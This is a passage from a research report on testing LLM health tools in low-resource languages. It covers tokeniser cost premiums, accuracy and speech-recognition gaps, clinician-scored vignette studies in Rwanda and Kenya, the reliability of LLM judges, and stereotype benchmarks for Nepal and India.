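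Writing questions locally is slow and expensive. Olatunji and colleagues paid contributors between $5 and $100 an hour. *AmharicStoryQA* (2026), which tests how well models understand stories, covers only Amharic because volunteers were scarce and the manual work was heavy, so its findings may not hold for other languages. A health programme with a small budget could use a corrected translation to compare languages and add a smaller set of locally written questions about the illnesses its clinics treat most often.

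### Why the same answer costs more in some languages

Before an LLM processes text, software called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces called tokens, which may be smaller than words. The tokeniser cuts some languages into many more tokens than others, which puts those languages at a disadvantage that accuracy scores do not measure.

Developers build the tokeniser's vocabulary before they train the model. In the most common method, software starts with single bytes, the basic units in which computers store text, and finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a large collection of writing. It joins that pair into a new token and repeats the process, often until it has 100,000 tokens or more. If "fever" appears thousands of times in the collection, the software might join *e* and *r*, then *f* and *e*, then *fe* and *v*, and finally *fev* and *er*, making the whole word one token. A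 word for fever in a language that hardly appears in the collection stays split into several tokens. Amharic is especially badly affected because each letter of its script takes up three bytes and can therefore need up to three tokens.

The developers then fix the vocabulary, and the system uses it to process every later request. Companies that sell access to LLMs usually charge by the token. The model produces its answer one token at a time, so an answer with more tokens takes longer. The model's context window, the number of tokens it can handle at once, is limited and has to hold the conversation so far and any reference material.

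Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, compared tokenisers on about 2,000 sentences with the same meaning in English and 19 African languages. The comparison uses a ratio called the premium:

premium = (tokens per word in the language) / (tokens per word in English)

The median premium on GPT-5's tokeniser was 1.88, but the premium was 7.4 for Amharic and 8.9 for text in N'Ko, a West African script. All 11 tokenisers in the main comparison used more tokens per word for every African language than for English. Gemma 4's had the lowest average premium, at 2.38, compared with 3.31 for the older GPT-4's. Organisations can therefore reduce this problem, but not remove it, by choosing a different model.

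One word can express more in some languages than in others, so Somide is not quite right to treat the premium as the extra cost of expressing the same meaning. "I will call you" is four words in English and one in Swahili, *nitakupigia*. If a tokeniser needs four tokens for the English and five for the Swahili, the premium is 5 (five tokens per word against one), but the Swahili uses only 25% more tokens. The published premiums probably overstate the cost for languages that build long words, such as Zulu and Amharic. Somide acknowledges that word counts are unreliable for some of these languages and also reports characters and bytes per token. Dividing the total tokens in one language by the total in the other, using passages with the same meaning, is a simpler way to estimate cost.

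Suppose this ratio is 3, and an English answer takes 200 tokens and four seconds. The same answer in the local language takes 600 tokens and 12 seconds, and costs three times as much to produce. If the developer limits answers to 300 tokens, the English answer fits but the local one stops halfway, perhaps before the line about when to go to the clinic. Testers should therefore record the cost, the waiting time and the share of unfinished answers in each language, using the limits that will apply in real use.

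### Where the gap begins

A model's accuracy across languages does not fall in proportion to the amount of text online in each one. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while languages of poorer countries are under-represented even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. These figures measure how much text exists, so they don't show how accurate a model is in those languages.

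*Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 4,917 published cases in ten languages. GPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first in 19.9% of cases in English and in 16.9% to 20.6% in the other languages. English makes up 43% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and Czech makes up only 1.0%, but GPT-4o still got 18% of the Czech cases right. Meditron3, a medical model, included the correct diagnosis among its first ten suggestions less often in English than in any other language tested.

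Czech had the smallest share of the ten languages, so the study could not show what happens below about 1%. *HealMed* included languages with fewer resources. The table gives the average drop in accuracy compared with English for the 14 models *HealMed* tested, on multiple-choice questions and on items asking whether one medical statement follows from another.

| Language | Average drop from English (percentage points) |
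|---|---|
| German, Spanish and Portuguese | 2.1 to 3.8 |
| Thai | 5.9 |
| Japanese | 6.1 |
| Chinese | 6.5 |
| Swahili | 15.4 |
| Zulu | 28.9 |

*HealMed* classed Thai as a lower-resource language, yet its drop was about the same as for Japanese and Chinese. In the symptom test, too, Thai scored 0.780, close to English at 0.791 and well above Malay at 0.735. Models seem to do tolerably well in a language once they have been trained on enough text in it, and to get worse quickly below that amount. The amount needed depends on the model.

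The strongest models have already greatly narrowed the gap between higher- and lower-resource languages. In *HealMed*, all five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged at least 79% across Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while none of the open or medically specialised models averaged more than 60%. Overall scores are a poor guide to how much these weaker models lose in lower-resource languages. Two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, both scored about 65% across the nine languages, but Qwen lost 26.8 points in the lower-resource languages and Gemma lost 9.7. Medical training did not close the gap either, since the three specialised models lost between 13.6 and 20.8 points. These losses matter for clinics with poor internet connections or strict privacy rules, which may have to run a smaller open model on their own computers.

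The size of the gap also depends on the task. Chimirri and colleagues gave GPT-4o lists of standard symptom terms that experts had translated and told it to answer in English, while a multiple-choice test requires only a letter, so neither shows whether a model can explain a treatment clearly in Zulu. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested somewhat older models on seven tasks in 14 African languages and found that translating into those languages was notably harder than the other tasks. When ten models wrote free-text answers for *HealMed*, half of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu ones had problems with medical terms. GPT-5.4 was an exception, scoring 4.35 out of 5 in the lower-resource languages and 4.31 in the others, but another LLM gave those marks and may have missed mistakes that a Zulu-speaking nurse would notice.

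When Jannah and colleagues added examples to their English instructions, GPT-5's F1 rose from 0.761 to 0.810. Writing the instructions in the language of the posts raised it only to 0.771. But the original English instructions gave the most even results across languages, so an organisation that picked the prompt with the best average could widen the gap between languages.

For the best current models, the gap on written questions seems modest in Swahili and Zulu, but we can't assume the same for Dagbani. *HealMed* grouped languages using a six-level scale of how well resourced they are, and covered none from the bottom two levels. Those languages have few translators and little text to build a benchmark from, so tests are most likely to leave out the people who are most likely to get poor answers.

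### What word error rate misses

Many people will speak to these systems instead of typing. Word error rate, the usual score for speech recognisers, counts every swapped, dropped or added word equally, whatever the word means. Suppose a nurse says the ten-word sentence "Give the baby five millilitres twice a day with food." One recogniser's only mistake is writing "nine" instead of "five", so its error rate is 10%, but the baby would get almost double the dose. Another writes "Give baby five millilitre twice day with food." It drops two words and changes one, so its error rate is 30%, even though the dose is still correct.

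Testers of health tools should separately report errors in words that can change what someone does, such as numbers, units, drug names and "not". It makes sense to agree on the list with clinicians before the test. A speech recogniser that gets 95% of all words right could still be unsafe if many of the remaining 5% are doses.

Word error rates are also hard to compare between languages. If a recogniser gets one sound wrong in "call", the error rate for "I will call you" is 25%. The Swahili equivalent is a single word, *nitakupigia*, so one wrong sound makes the error rate 100%. Where a language has no settled spelling, a spelling that any reader would accept can be counted as an error. Counting wrong characters instead of wrong words reduces the first problem, and accepting several spellings reduces the second. The fairest check is probably to ask native speakers whether they could act correctly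 on the transcript.

*AfriVox* (2026) tested speech systems on 20 African languages and on more than 100 African accents of English. The systems had trouble with unscripted speech, which is a concern because that is how patients describe their symptoms. Performance also varied widely among the languages that the systems were supposed to support, so a developer's listing of a language is weak evidence that the tool will work in it.

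Further training can greatly reduce errors. *AfriVox* reports that training one model on three Nigerian languages cut its word error rate by up to 54%. This is a relative reduction, so an error rate of 60% would fall to about 28%, which would still leave more than one word in four wrong.

### Accents and mixed languages

People who speak English to a health tool are not safe from these problems. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares recognisers on English speech with different accents. These are its word error rates for two versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser:

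| Accent | Whisper medium | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Australian | 6.4% | 5.2% |
| US | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| England | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| African | 11.5% | 13.0% |
| Indian | 13.2% | 19.0% |

The larger model makes fewer errors on the four accents that already had the lowest error rates and more on the other two. A test made up mostly of American and British voices would show an improvement, but a programme in India that switched to the larger model could see errors rise by almost half. Testers should therefore repeat the accent test whenever a supplier changes the model.

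The label "African" covers many accents, so the 13% figure may hide large differences within the continent. It is still far below the 56% to 64% that Moore and colleagues found for three Ghanaian languages. The comparison is rough because the recordings and recognisers were different, but it suggests that speaking an African language is a much greater disadvantage than speaking English with an African accent.

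To test accents fairly, speakers from each group should say the same things on similar equipment. Each group also needs enough speakers, because a hundred recordings of one person reveal more about that person's voice than about the accent. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* includes a set of 12 speakers with Chinese, Indian, Spanish and South African accents, an average of three for each, which is too few to separate the accent from the individual. One useful feature of its design is that human experts and the software both assess how intelligible the speakers are. If people understand two groups equally well and a recogniser does not, the recogniser is at fault.

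Some newer models take in sound directly and reply without producing a transcript, so testers have to judge the replies instead of calculating a word error rate. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) did this for three models and six English accents. In 88% of comparisons the replies were equally respectful, but some were less helpful. The largest difference was in LFM2-Audio, whose replies scored 0.59 points lower for Eastern European accents than for southern British ones. When the LLM acting as judge picked the best and worst replies from a group instead of scoring each one, no accent's results differed significantly from those for mainstream US English. The evidence for an effect is therefore weak, but a test that looked only for rudeness could easily miss one.

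*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models that accept speech and found that their answers were fairly stable across speakers' demographic groups but changed a lot with the language and the order of the answer options. If the order differs between languages, testers could mistake its effect for an effect of language. They should use the same order in every language and repeat the test with several orders.

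Many people also mix languages within a sentence. A health worker in Ghana might speak Twi but say "paracetamol" and "five ml" in English. Sometimes this is unavoidable, because Moore and colleagues found that some English health terms have no local equivalent. A speech recogniser designed only for Twi may replace the English words with Twi words that sound similar. It is then most likely to get the drug and dose wrong, even if most of the sentence is correct.

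A benchmark that labels each recording with a single language can easily miss errors that occur when speakers mix languages, particularly if the speakers read from a script with the mixing removed. Testers need recordings of ordinary conversation, marked to show where the speaker changes language. They can then report errors separately for the words in each language and for the words on either side of a change.

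Testers should also count answers in the wrong language separately from answers that mix languages. *HealMed* put both in one category, which covered 17% of the Swahili answers and 31% of the Zulu ones. Someone who speaks only Zulu cannot use an answer in English, but a Zulu answer that keeps the English name of a drug may help them recognise it on the packet.

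## Local questions scored by local experts

Multiple-choice tests cannot measure how well a model explains a treatment or plans a patient's care. To test this, researchers collect questions from local health workers and ask local doctors to score the answers. In studies in Rwanda and Kenya that used this method, local clinicians answered the same questions as the models, so the main comparison is with the help people can get now.

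### From a recorded question to a score

Rutunda and colleagues trained 101 Rwandan community health workers for a day in how to describe a case. Each question had to cover the patient's symptoms, the background, the health worker's own assessment and the action taken. Over three weeks, the health workers recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda on phones the team supplied.

Six nurses listened to the recordings and rejected 1,534 that were inaudible, incomplete or too vague to answer, which left 5,609. Eight linguists then corrected the software's transcripts and English translations. They left 96% of GPT-4o's translations unchanged, but only 21% of those from a local tool, Mbaza MT.

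Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses wrote answers to the questions as if running an advice line for health workers. Five LLMs answered the same questions in English, and four of them also produced usable answers in Kinyarwanda.

Six other Rwandan doctors scored the answers to a random sample of 524 questions. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria: agreement with medical consensus, understanding of the question, knowledge, reasoning, irrelevant content, omissions, severity of possible harm, likelihood of harm, clarity, fit with local conditions, and demographic bias. Two doctors independently scored each answer. If their scores differed by more than one point, they discussed the answer with a third doctor. The doctors could not resolve their disagreements on 18 questions, so the team dropped these and analysed the remaining 506.

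| Work in the Rwandan study | Cost per item |
|---|---|
| A nurse checks and sorts a question | $0.48 |
| A linguist reviews a question | $1.13 |
| A senior nurse answers a question | $3.80 |
| A general practitioner answers a question | $5.43 |
| A doctor scores an answer | $9.17 |
| An LLM answers a question in English | $0.0035 |
| An LLM answers a question in Kinyarwanda | $0.0044 |

The health workers received a phone and money for travel but no pay for their time. Scoring was the most expensive step and would be far too expensive to use for checking a live service. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question every working day, scoring all the answers would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the study's rate.

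In English, Gemini-2 scored highest, with an average of 4.56 points, followed by GPT-4o with 4.53. All five models beat the local clinicians, and Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points across the criteria. These models are now old, so current ones would probably do at least as well.

### The Kenyan version

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method, entirely in English. In three counties, 145 nurses wrote 7,606 cases. Fifty-one medical graduates rejected unsuitable cases and answered the rest by hand, and the team then removed 231 poor or incomplete answers. For scoring, the team selected up to 46 cases from each of 12 areas of nursing, 507 in all, which gave less common areas such as newborn care as much weight as everyday ones.

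Working in pairs, six family physicians, each with 10 to 16 years' experience, scored the answers without knowing who had written them. They discussed any difference of more than one point, and a third physician decided if they still disagreed. When the scores differed by exactly one point, the team used the lower score. This rule lowers scores most for answers on which the raters disagree, so it can slightly change the score gap between two sources of advice.

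The five models scored higher than the clinicians on 9 of the 11 criteria. The gap was largest for omissions, where clinicians averaged 2.58 points and the models between 4.16 and 4.68. On the likelihood of harm, clinicians scored 3.68 and every model at least 4.54. Clinicians and models scored about the same on irrelevant content and demographic bias.

More than half of the Kenyan clinicians (27 of 51) had less than a year's professional experience. Mwaniki and colleagues explain that early-career doctors often advise nurses in Kenyan primary care, so they fairly represent the help nurses currently get. But the result doesn't show that the models would beat experienced doctors. The team also gave the two groups different tasks, telling the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare and use local guidelines, and asking the clinicians for practical advice to a nurse. Removing the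 clinicians' worst answers, however, favoured the clinicians by raising their average.

The Rwandan comparison has a related weakness. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the general practitioners who answered had two to five years' experience and the doctors who scored them had three to five. With so little extra experience, the raters may miss the same things as the people they are rating.

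### What the Kinyarwanda result means

The four models that could answer in Kinyarwanda scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English. This is the closest either study comes to measuring bias, but the questions in the two languages were different. The doctors scored answers to 416 questions in English and another 108 in Kinyarwanda, or 401 and 105 after the exclusions.

The team chose the questions at random, so neither set should be systematically harder, but one could be harder by chance. If scores vary between questions as much as Gemini-2's English scores did (a standard deviation of 0.58), the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.12 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.27. Mwaniki and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the Rwandan one, put the drop at 0.2 to 0.3 points.

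The models had already answered every question in both languages, so the doctors could have scored both answers to each of 253 questions without doing any more scoring. If a question's scores in the two languages had a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.07 points. The two answers would need to go to different doctors, or to the same doctors some weeks apart, so that the first answer did not influence the second score.

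The 0.15 figure also excludes the worst failure, by the medical model Meditron-70B, which averaged 3.99 points in English but produced unusable output in Kinyarwanda. If the doctors had given all its Kinyarwanda answers the minimum of 1 point, the average drop across all five models would have been about 0.7.

An average does not show whether many answers became slightly worse or a few became dangerous. If one answer in 20 fell from 5 points to 2 and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by 0.15. So testers should also report the share of answers in each language that score 1 or 2 for possible harm.

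Answers in Kinyarwanda averaged 1,173 tokens, compared with 905 in English, although the word counts were similar. The Kinyarwanda answers cost about 25% more, but the difference hardly matters because each cost less than half a cent.

### How far experts agree

A score means little if another doctor would have given a very different one. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

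A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On a five-point scale, weighted kappa treats a difference of three points as more serious than a difference of one. In Kenya, weighted kappa across the criteria ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the clinicians' answers and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models' answers.

A low kappa can partly result from high scores. Suppose two doctors each score the same 100 answers, giving 95 of them a 5 and the other five a 4, but choose different answers for the 4s. They agree on 90 answers. They would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is −0.05, even though their scores hardly differ. In such cases, a low kappa mainly shows that the scale cannot separate good answers from slightly better ones.

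When raters disagree, an average over 500 cases is more reliable than a judgment of one answer, because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. Averaging does not remove quirks that the raters share, and all six Rwandan raters came from the same hospital, so a habit of that hospital could have affected every score.

Narrower questions may help raters agree. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers were correct, with an average kappa of 0.61 between pairs. They agreed much less about how difficult the questions were. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, narrows the questions further by giving each case its own checklist of yes-or-no items, such as whether the answer recommends a pregnancy test. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), Hisada, Orimo and colleagues adapted 79 of these cases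 for Japan. Pairs of physicians who applied the adapted checklists to the same answers agreed on 76% of items, with a kappa of 0.51. This kappa is near the top of the Kenyan range, so checklists reduce disagreement but don't eliminate it.

A checklist also has to suit the place where the system is used. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, S and colleagues (2025) ran an Indian women's health chatbot on HealthBench. The chatbot lost marks on a question about the cost of a contraceptive coil because it gave Indian prices and the checklist required US insurance details. Translating the checklist would not have fixed this. When Hisada and colleagues compared their adapted items with plain translations, the verdict changed for 17.7% of the items they had modified, compared with 7.3% when they graded the same thing again.

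### What these designs miss

The Rwandan study collected spoken questions but did not test speech recognition. The health workers had instructions to record in a quiet place, the nurses rejected unclear recordings, and the linguists corrected the transcripts before any model saw them. A live service would still receive the rejected fifth of the questions, and nobody would correct the transcripts of the rest. The 0.15-point drop therefore measures the models' weakness in Kinyarwanda but not the loss from speech recognition. Researchers could measure that loss by comparing raw and corrected transcripts, as Dalmia and colleagues did.

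Answer length may have favoured the models. The Kenyan clinicians wrote a median of 100 words by hand, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. Longer answers have more room for diagnoses and warnings, which helps explain the gap in omissions. The criterion for irrelevant content should have penalised padding, but clinicians and models scored almost the same on it. At 200 words a minute, a nurse would need about five minutes to read a median-length answer from the model with the longest answers, and 30 seconds to read one from a clinician.

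Williams and colleagues estimated how strongly length affected the Rwandan doctors' scores. Each increase of one standard deviation in length raised the odds of a higher score by 20%, a fairly small effect. This may not be a bias, since longer answers can be better. The doctors also tended to favour answers from other people, so a preference for the style of LLMs probably doesn't explain the models' lead. Limiting both people and models to 150 words would test directly whether the lead depends on length.

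Hiding who wrote each answer does not solve this problem, because a rater can often guess that 1,000 well-organised words came from a model. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge this. Rutunda and colleagues do not mention hiding authorship.

The scores for demographic bias are even less informative. In Kenya, the clinicians averaged 4.86 out of 5 for avoiding it and the models between 4.91 and 4.94. These scores suggest that few answers were openly prejudiced. But unequal treatment shows only when answers are compared, and the doctors judged each answer alone. A model might tell a farm labourer with stomach pain to wait two days and a teacher with the same pain to see a doctor that afternoon. Each answer could seem reasonable on its own, and both could score 5. Testers would need to use matched pairs to find the difference.

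Experts' approval also doesn't prove that the advice was right. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the plan for a follow-up study in Rwanda, partly addresses this. Panels of three doctors will read transcripts of real consultations and decide whether each patient needed a referral. They will then decide again after learning what happened to the patient in the 5 or 14 days after the consultation. Testing whether advice changes what clinicians do requires trials, such as the one at Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics.

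### Replacing the experts with another model

A cheaper method is to have a second LLM, known as an LLM judge, score the answers. Testers give the judge the question, the answer and the scoring guide, often with a few examples that experts have scored, and it returns a score for each criterion. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the most expensive judge cost about $0.12 per answer, compared with $9.17 for a doctor.

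They tested five judges on the Rwandan answers that the doctors had already scored. They called a judge equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude-4.1-Opus, met this standard on 4 of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 scored too low on 8 criteria, and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored too high on 8. A weighted average of three judges was equivalent on 5 criteria, but this may overstate its agreement with the doctors, because the team used the same doctors' scores to choose the weights and to test the result.

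None of the LLM judges could assess demographic bias. They gave almost every answer full marks, including answers in which the Rwandan doctors saw some bias. Some also favoured longer answers far more than the doctors did. An increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini. Agreement between LLM judges is weak evidence that they score as doctors would, since the average kappa was 0.53 between pairs of LLMs but only 0.22 between an LLM and a doctor.

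A judge's error cancels out when testers compare languages only if it is the same in every language. MedGemma's distance from the doctors' scores grew by 0.24 points in Kinyarwanda because it scored more leniently. This shift is larger than the 0.15-point gap between the languages, so a test that relied on MedGemma could have found that the models were better in Kinyarwanda. GPT-5 became harsher by 0.12 points, which would have nearly doubled the gap. Claude's distance grew by only 0.05 points.

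Evidence from other languages is similarly mixed:

- Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested four open models as judges in 27 languages. On translations involving African languages, the judges' scores had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.46 with human scores. Translating the judge's instructions into Yoruba lowered one model's scores by an average of 2.16 points out of 5, although the texts it was judging had not changed. These are small and fairly old models, and stronger ones may be steadier.
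- In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), GPT-5.2 mostly scored language lessons lower than native speakers did across ten African languages. The disagreement was larger for Yoruba and Zulu than for Amharic or Somali.
- Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, found that an LLM judge agreed with human scores on the quality of the Igbo but not on whether statements about Igbo culture were true.
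- *HealMed* compared its LLM judge with medical experts on 45 answers per language. The scores were within one point of each other for 96% of the Thai answers but only 64% of the Japanese ones, so the amount of text available in a language does not reliably predict how well a judge works in it.

The language of the scoring guide can also create a gap in scores between languages. In exploratory checks for *Judging the Judges* (2026), English answers to Spanish questions often scored higher than Spanish answers when the guide was in English. Translating the guide into Spanish raised the Spanish scores. If a test uses an English guide for every language, a fault in the scoring could therefore look like a fault in the model.

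The strongest evidence in favour of LLM judges comes from South Africa. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, used three LLMs to score diagnoses for 300 hospital cases. On average the LLMs gave lower scores than the expert panels, but they ranked the diagnoses in a similar order. After the team calibrated the scores by converting each one to the expert score it usually corresponds to, the LLMs matched or beat a second panel of experts on every measure. The LLMs also missed fewer dangerous errors, rating about 4% of the harmful diagnoses as much safer than the first panel had, compared with 17% for the second panel. However, the second panel scored only 30 diagnoses.

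Rouillard and colleagues gave their judges the experts' diagnosis and reasoning for each case, so the judges mainly had to compare two answers. This was easier than the task given to the judges in the Rwandan study, who had to rely on their own knowledge of what good advice was. Supplying an expert's answer is probably the most useful improvement a health programme can make to automated scoring. The programme has to pay an expert once for every test question, but it can reuse the answer each time it tests a new model.

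Any calibration should be separate for each language, since a correction based on English scores would not fix a judge's leniency in Kinyarwanda. Local experts must therefore score a sample of answers in every language, a step researchers often skip. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges for several languages or for low-resource ones. In 23 of them, researchers had compared the judge with human or accepted answers in at least one language, though sometimes only in English. Eight had no such check, and three of those covered low-resource languages. A programme that can afford expert scoring in only some languages should start with those that have the least evidence, and keep human raters for possible harm, local fit and demographic bias.

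## Tests for stereotypes and for foreign assumptions

The doctors in Rwanda and Kenya reported almost no demographic bias, but they judged each answer alone. Stereotype tests compare outputs by changing the group named in a sentence, question or story and recording how the model's output changes. Related tests check whether a model assumes a foreign setting, for example by suggesting lasagne for an Eid meal in Lahore.

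### Three test formats

An LLM writes by estimating how likely each possible next token is. With matched sentences, testers use these estimates to see which group a model links with a trait. Suppose they want to compare hill people and valley people on punctuality:

score = average log-probability of "are punctual" after "Hill people" − average log-probability of "are punctual" after "Valley people"

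Log-probabilities are negative, and values closer to zero mean more likely text. If the averages per token are −2.0 and −2.3, the score is 0.3, so the model seems biased in favour of hill people. *SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of score on stereotypes in 16 languages.

One pair can mislead, because a model may rate almost any statement as more likely after "Hill people". Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, therefore add a second pair with the opposite trait and subtract its score from the first. If the averages for "are always late" are −1.8 and −2.4, the second score is 0.6 and the corrected score is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, so the model links hill people with lateness after all. On 17% to 30% of the *SHADES* stereotypes the researchers tested, models rated both a trait and its opposite as more likely for the same group. Llama-3.1-8B,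 for example, rated both "good at math" and "bad at math" as more likely after "Girls" than after "Boys".

Testers can also ask a question that the text does not settle: "A man from the hills and a man from the valley came to the meeting. Who was late?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. BBQ, a widely used English benchmark, contains many such questions. A simple score is:

score = (answers that fit the stereotype − answers that go against it) / all questions

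Suppose a test of the stereotype that valley people are late asks whether a valley man or a hill man was late, without giving enough information to tell. A model that answers "can't tell" 80 times in 100, names the valley man 14 times and names the hill man 6 times scores 0.08, which is the difference between 14 and 6 divided by 100. A model that names the valley man 54 times and the hill man 46 times gets the same score, although it guessed every time, so testers should also report the share of right answers. They should ask who was on time as well, because a model that picks the valley man whatever the question would otherwise look prejudiced.

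In the third format, the model writes freely and testers score the text afterwards. They might request stories about characters with hill names and valley names, then compare how often an adjective appears in each set:

odds ratio = (uses of the adjective / all other adjectives, in hill stories) / (the same fraction in valley stories)

If "punctual" makes up 30 of 1,000 adjectives in the hill stories and 10 of 1,000 in the valley stories, the odds ratio is about 3.1. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) used this measure to compare Arabic-language stories about characters with Arab and Western names. "Poor" was more typical of the stories about Arab characters and "wealthy" of those about Western ones, and many Arab characters were born into a "poor and modest family".

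Counting adjectives misses what a plot implies. People from the culture can judge whole stories, but that is expensive. In *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) instead used software to measure how closely 54 generated texts resembled authentic Rajasthani, Tamil and Bengali literature. Similarity fell by 0.11 to 0.27 when the prompts were in the regional language instead of English. However, the authentic texts were English translations and the software was built for English, so the measurement method may account for much of the drop.

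### What American tests leave out

Pandey and Chhetri (2026) note that StereoSet, a common English benchmark, covers broad gender and racial stereotypes but leaves out caste, indigenous identity, regional religious practice and the urban-rural divide. In Nepal, which has more than 125 caste and ethnic groups, a model could pass StereoSet and still describe a Dalit applicant, from the bottom of the caste hierarchy, as unsuited to technical work.

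Translating a test does not add the missing groups, and it can damage the existing items. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) put 362 English test items into seven languages with Google Translate, which turned the name Ebony into the wood and "African American" into "African". Swahili does not distinguish "he" from "she", so sentences that differed only in the pronoun became identical, and Kumar had to drop 14 Swahili items whose two versions matched. Even a good translation would keep American signals of identity and could miss local ones, such as a surname that marks caste for a Nepali reader but may mean nothing to an American test writer.

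Local versions therefore need local knowledge. For *SHADES*, 43 native and fluent speakers wrote down stereotypes they knew from places where they had lived. They translated these into English, their shared language, and then into the other languages. Speakers also marked whether people in the regions they knew would recognise each stereotype. This produced 304 stereotypes from 37 regions, with 443 contrasting sentences. Gender stereotypes were by far the most widely shared.

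*SeeGULL Multilingual* (Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) used LLMs to generate candidate stereotypes, which people in 23 regions then checked. This produced more than 25,000 items in 20 languages. The method is much faster than collecting stereotypes from volunteers, but it misses any that the LLMs don't generate. Relying on volunteers leaves gaps too. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that *SHADES* may miss stereotypes about minorities within a region, and they list Sub-Saharan Africa among the areas still to cover.

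Matched sentences are also harder to write in languages other than English. In French, replacing *femmes* (women) with *hommes* (men) in "women are nice" changes the adjective from *gentilles* to *gentils*, so the pair differs in two words. The *SHADES* templates mark which word forms fit each gap. *SHADES* restricts access to its data, most tightly for languages with few such resources, because people could use the templates to mass-produce stereotypes in languages that have little other text online.

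### Caste, religion and region in Nepal and India

Pandey and Chhetri built a Nepali test of 2,412 sentence pairs, split about evenly between gender, race, and social and religious customs. They drew on earlier research, census data and documented cases of prejudice. Each pair consists of a stereotype and a sentence that contradicts it. Reviewers confirmed the category of 92% of the pairs. All the prompts were in English, so the test may miss prejudices that would appear in Nepali.

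Seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B, rated their agreement with each sentence from 0 to 100. The bias score was the share of pairs in which a model agreed more with the stereotype:

agreement bias = pairs with higher agreement for the stereotype / all pairs

It ranged from 0.36 to 0.43 and was higher when the model's output was set to be more random. Some of this may reflect knowledge rather than prejudice. One pair contrasts a sentence about temples barring Dalits with one about temples welcoming every caste. A model's agreement with the first sentence could reflect accurate information that such exclusion happens, rather than approval of the exclusion, but the test would still count it as bias.

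In a second test, the models received the first six words of a stereotyped sentence and continued it. Software then compared the wording of each continuation with both sentences in the pair. Pandey and Chhetri report that 74% to 75.5% of continuations were stereotyped, but this figure is hard to trust. They say a continuation counted as stereotyped only if its similarity to the stereotyped sentence was above 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average similarity was about 0.22, so no more than 32% of continuations could have passed 0.7. The opening words also favour the stereotype. For example, "Tharu men are naturally good at" already begins a generalisation about an ethnic group.

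For India, Bhatnagar (2026), in *Safety Alignment Illusion*, introduced INCLUDE, a benchmark of 2,604 prompts about caste, religion, region, social class, spoken language and combinations of these. A panel of 20 teachers, academics and native speakers reviewed the stereotypes. GPT-4o translated the English prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and bilingual panel members corrected them. Bhatnagar tested ten models, six of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. For these, each prompt had a gap that either a stereotyped or an opposite word could fill:

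bias score = loss for the opposite word − loss for the stereotyped word

Loss is the average log-probability with the minus sign removed, so more likely words have a lower loss. Bhatnagar set negative scores to zero before averaging.

In Bhatnagar's paired test of the same prompts across languages, English produced significantly less bias than each of the other five languages. The averages give a different order, with Bengali highest at 1.46, English third at 1.40 and Hinglish lowest at 1.30. The results can differ because the paired test uses ranks, while a few very large scores can raise an average. The effect of language was small, at 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1.

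Replacing negative scores with zero also inflates the average. Scores of +2 and −2 average 0, but after the change they average 1. A language in which the model's estimates simply vary more would therefore look more biased. Bengali was also the language in which reviewers agreed least about whether the translations kept the strength of the stereotype.

In the closed models the order reversed, and English had the highest bias. This says little about closed chatbots, because all four were embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search for similar passages. Bhatnagar scored them differently, by how much closer a group's name lay to a stereotyped word than to an opposite one:

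bias score = similarity(group, stereotyped word) − similarity(group, opposite word)

An embedding model can still do harm, for example by ranking the wrong documents first when a chatbot looks up an answer. But the reversal compares two kinds of software on different scales. Bhatnagar attributes the open-weight result to safety training that concentrates on English, but that cannot be the whole explanation because one of the six models was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 without such training.

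### Foreign names, foods and sources

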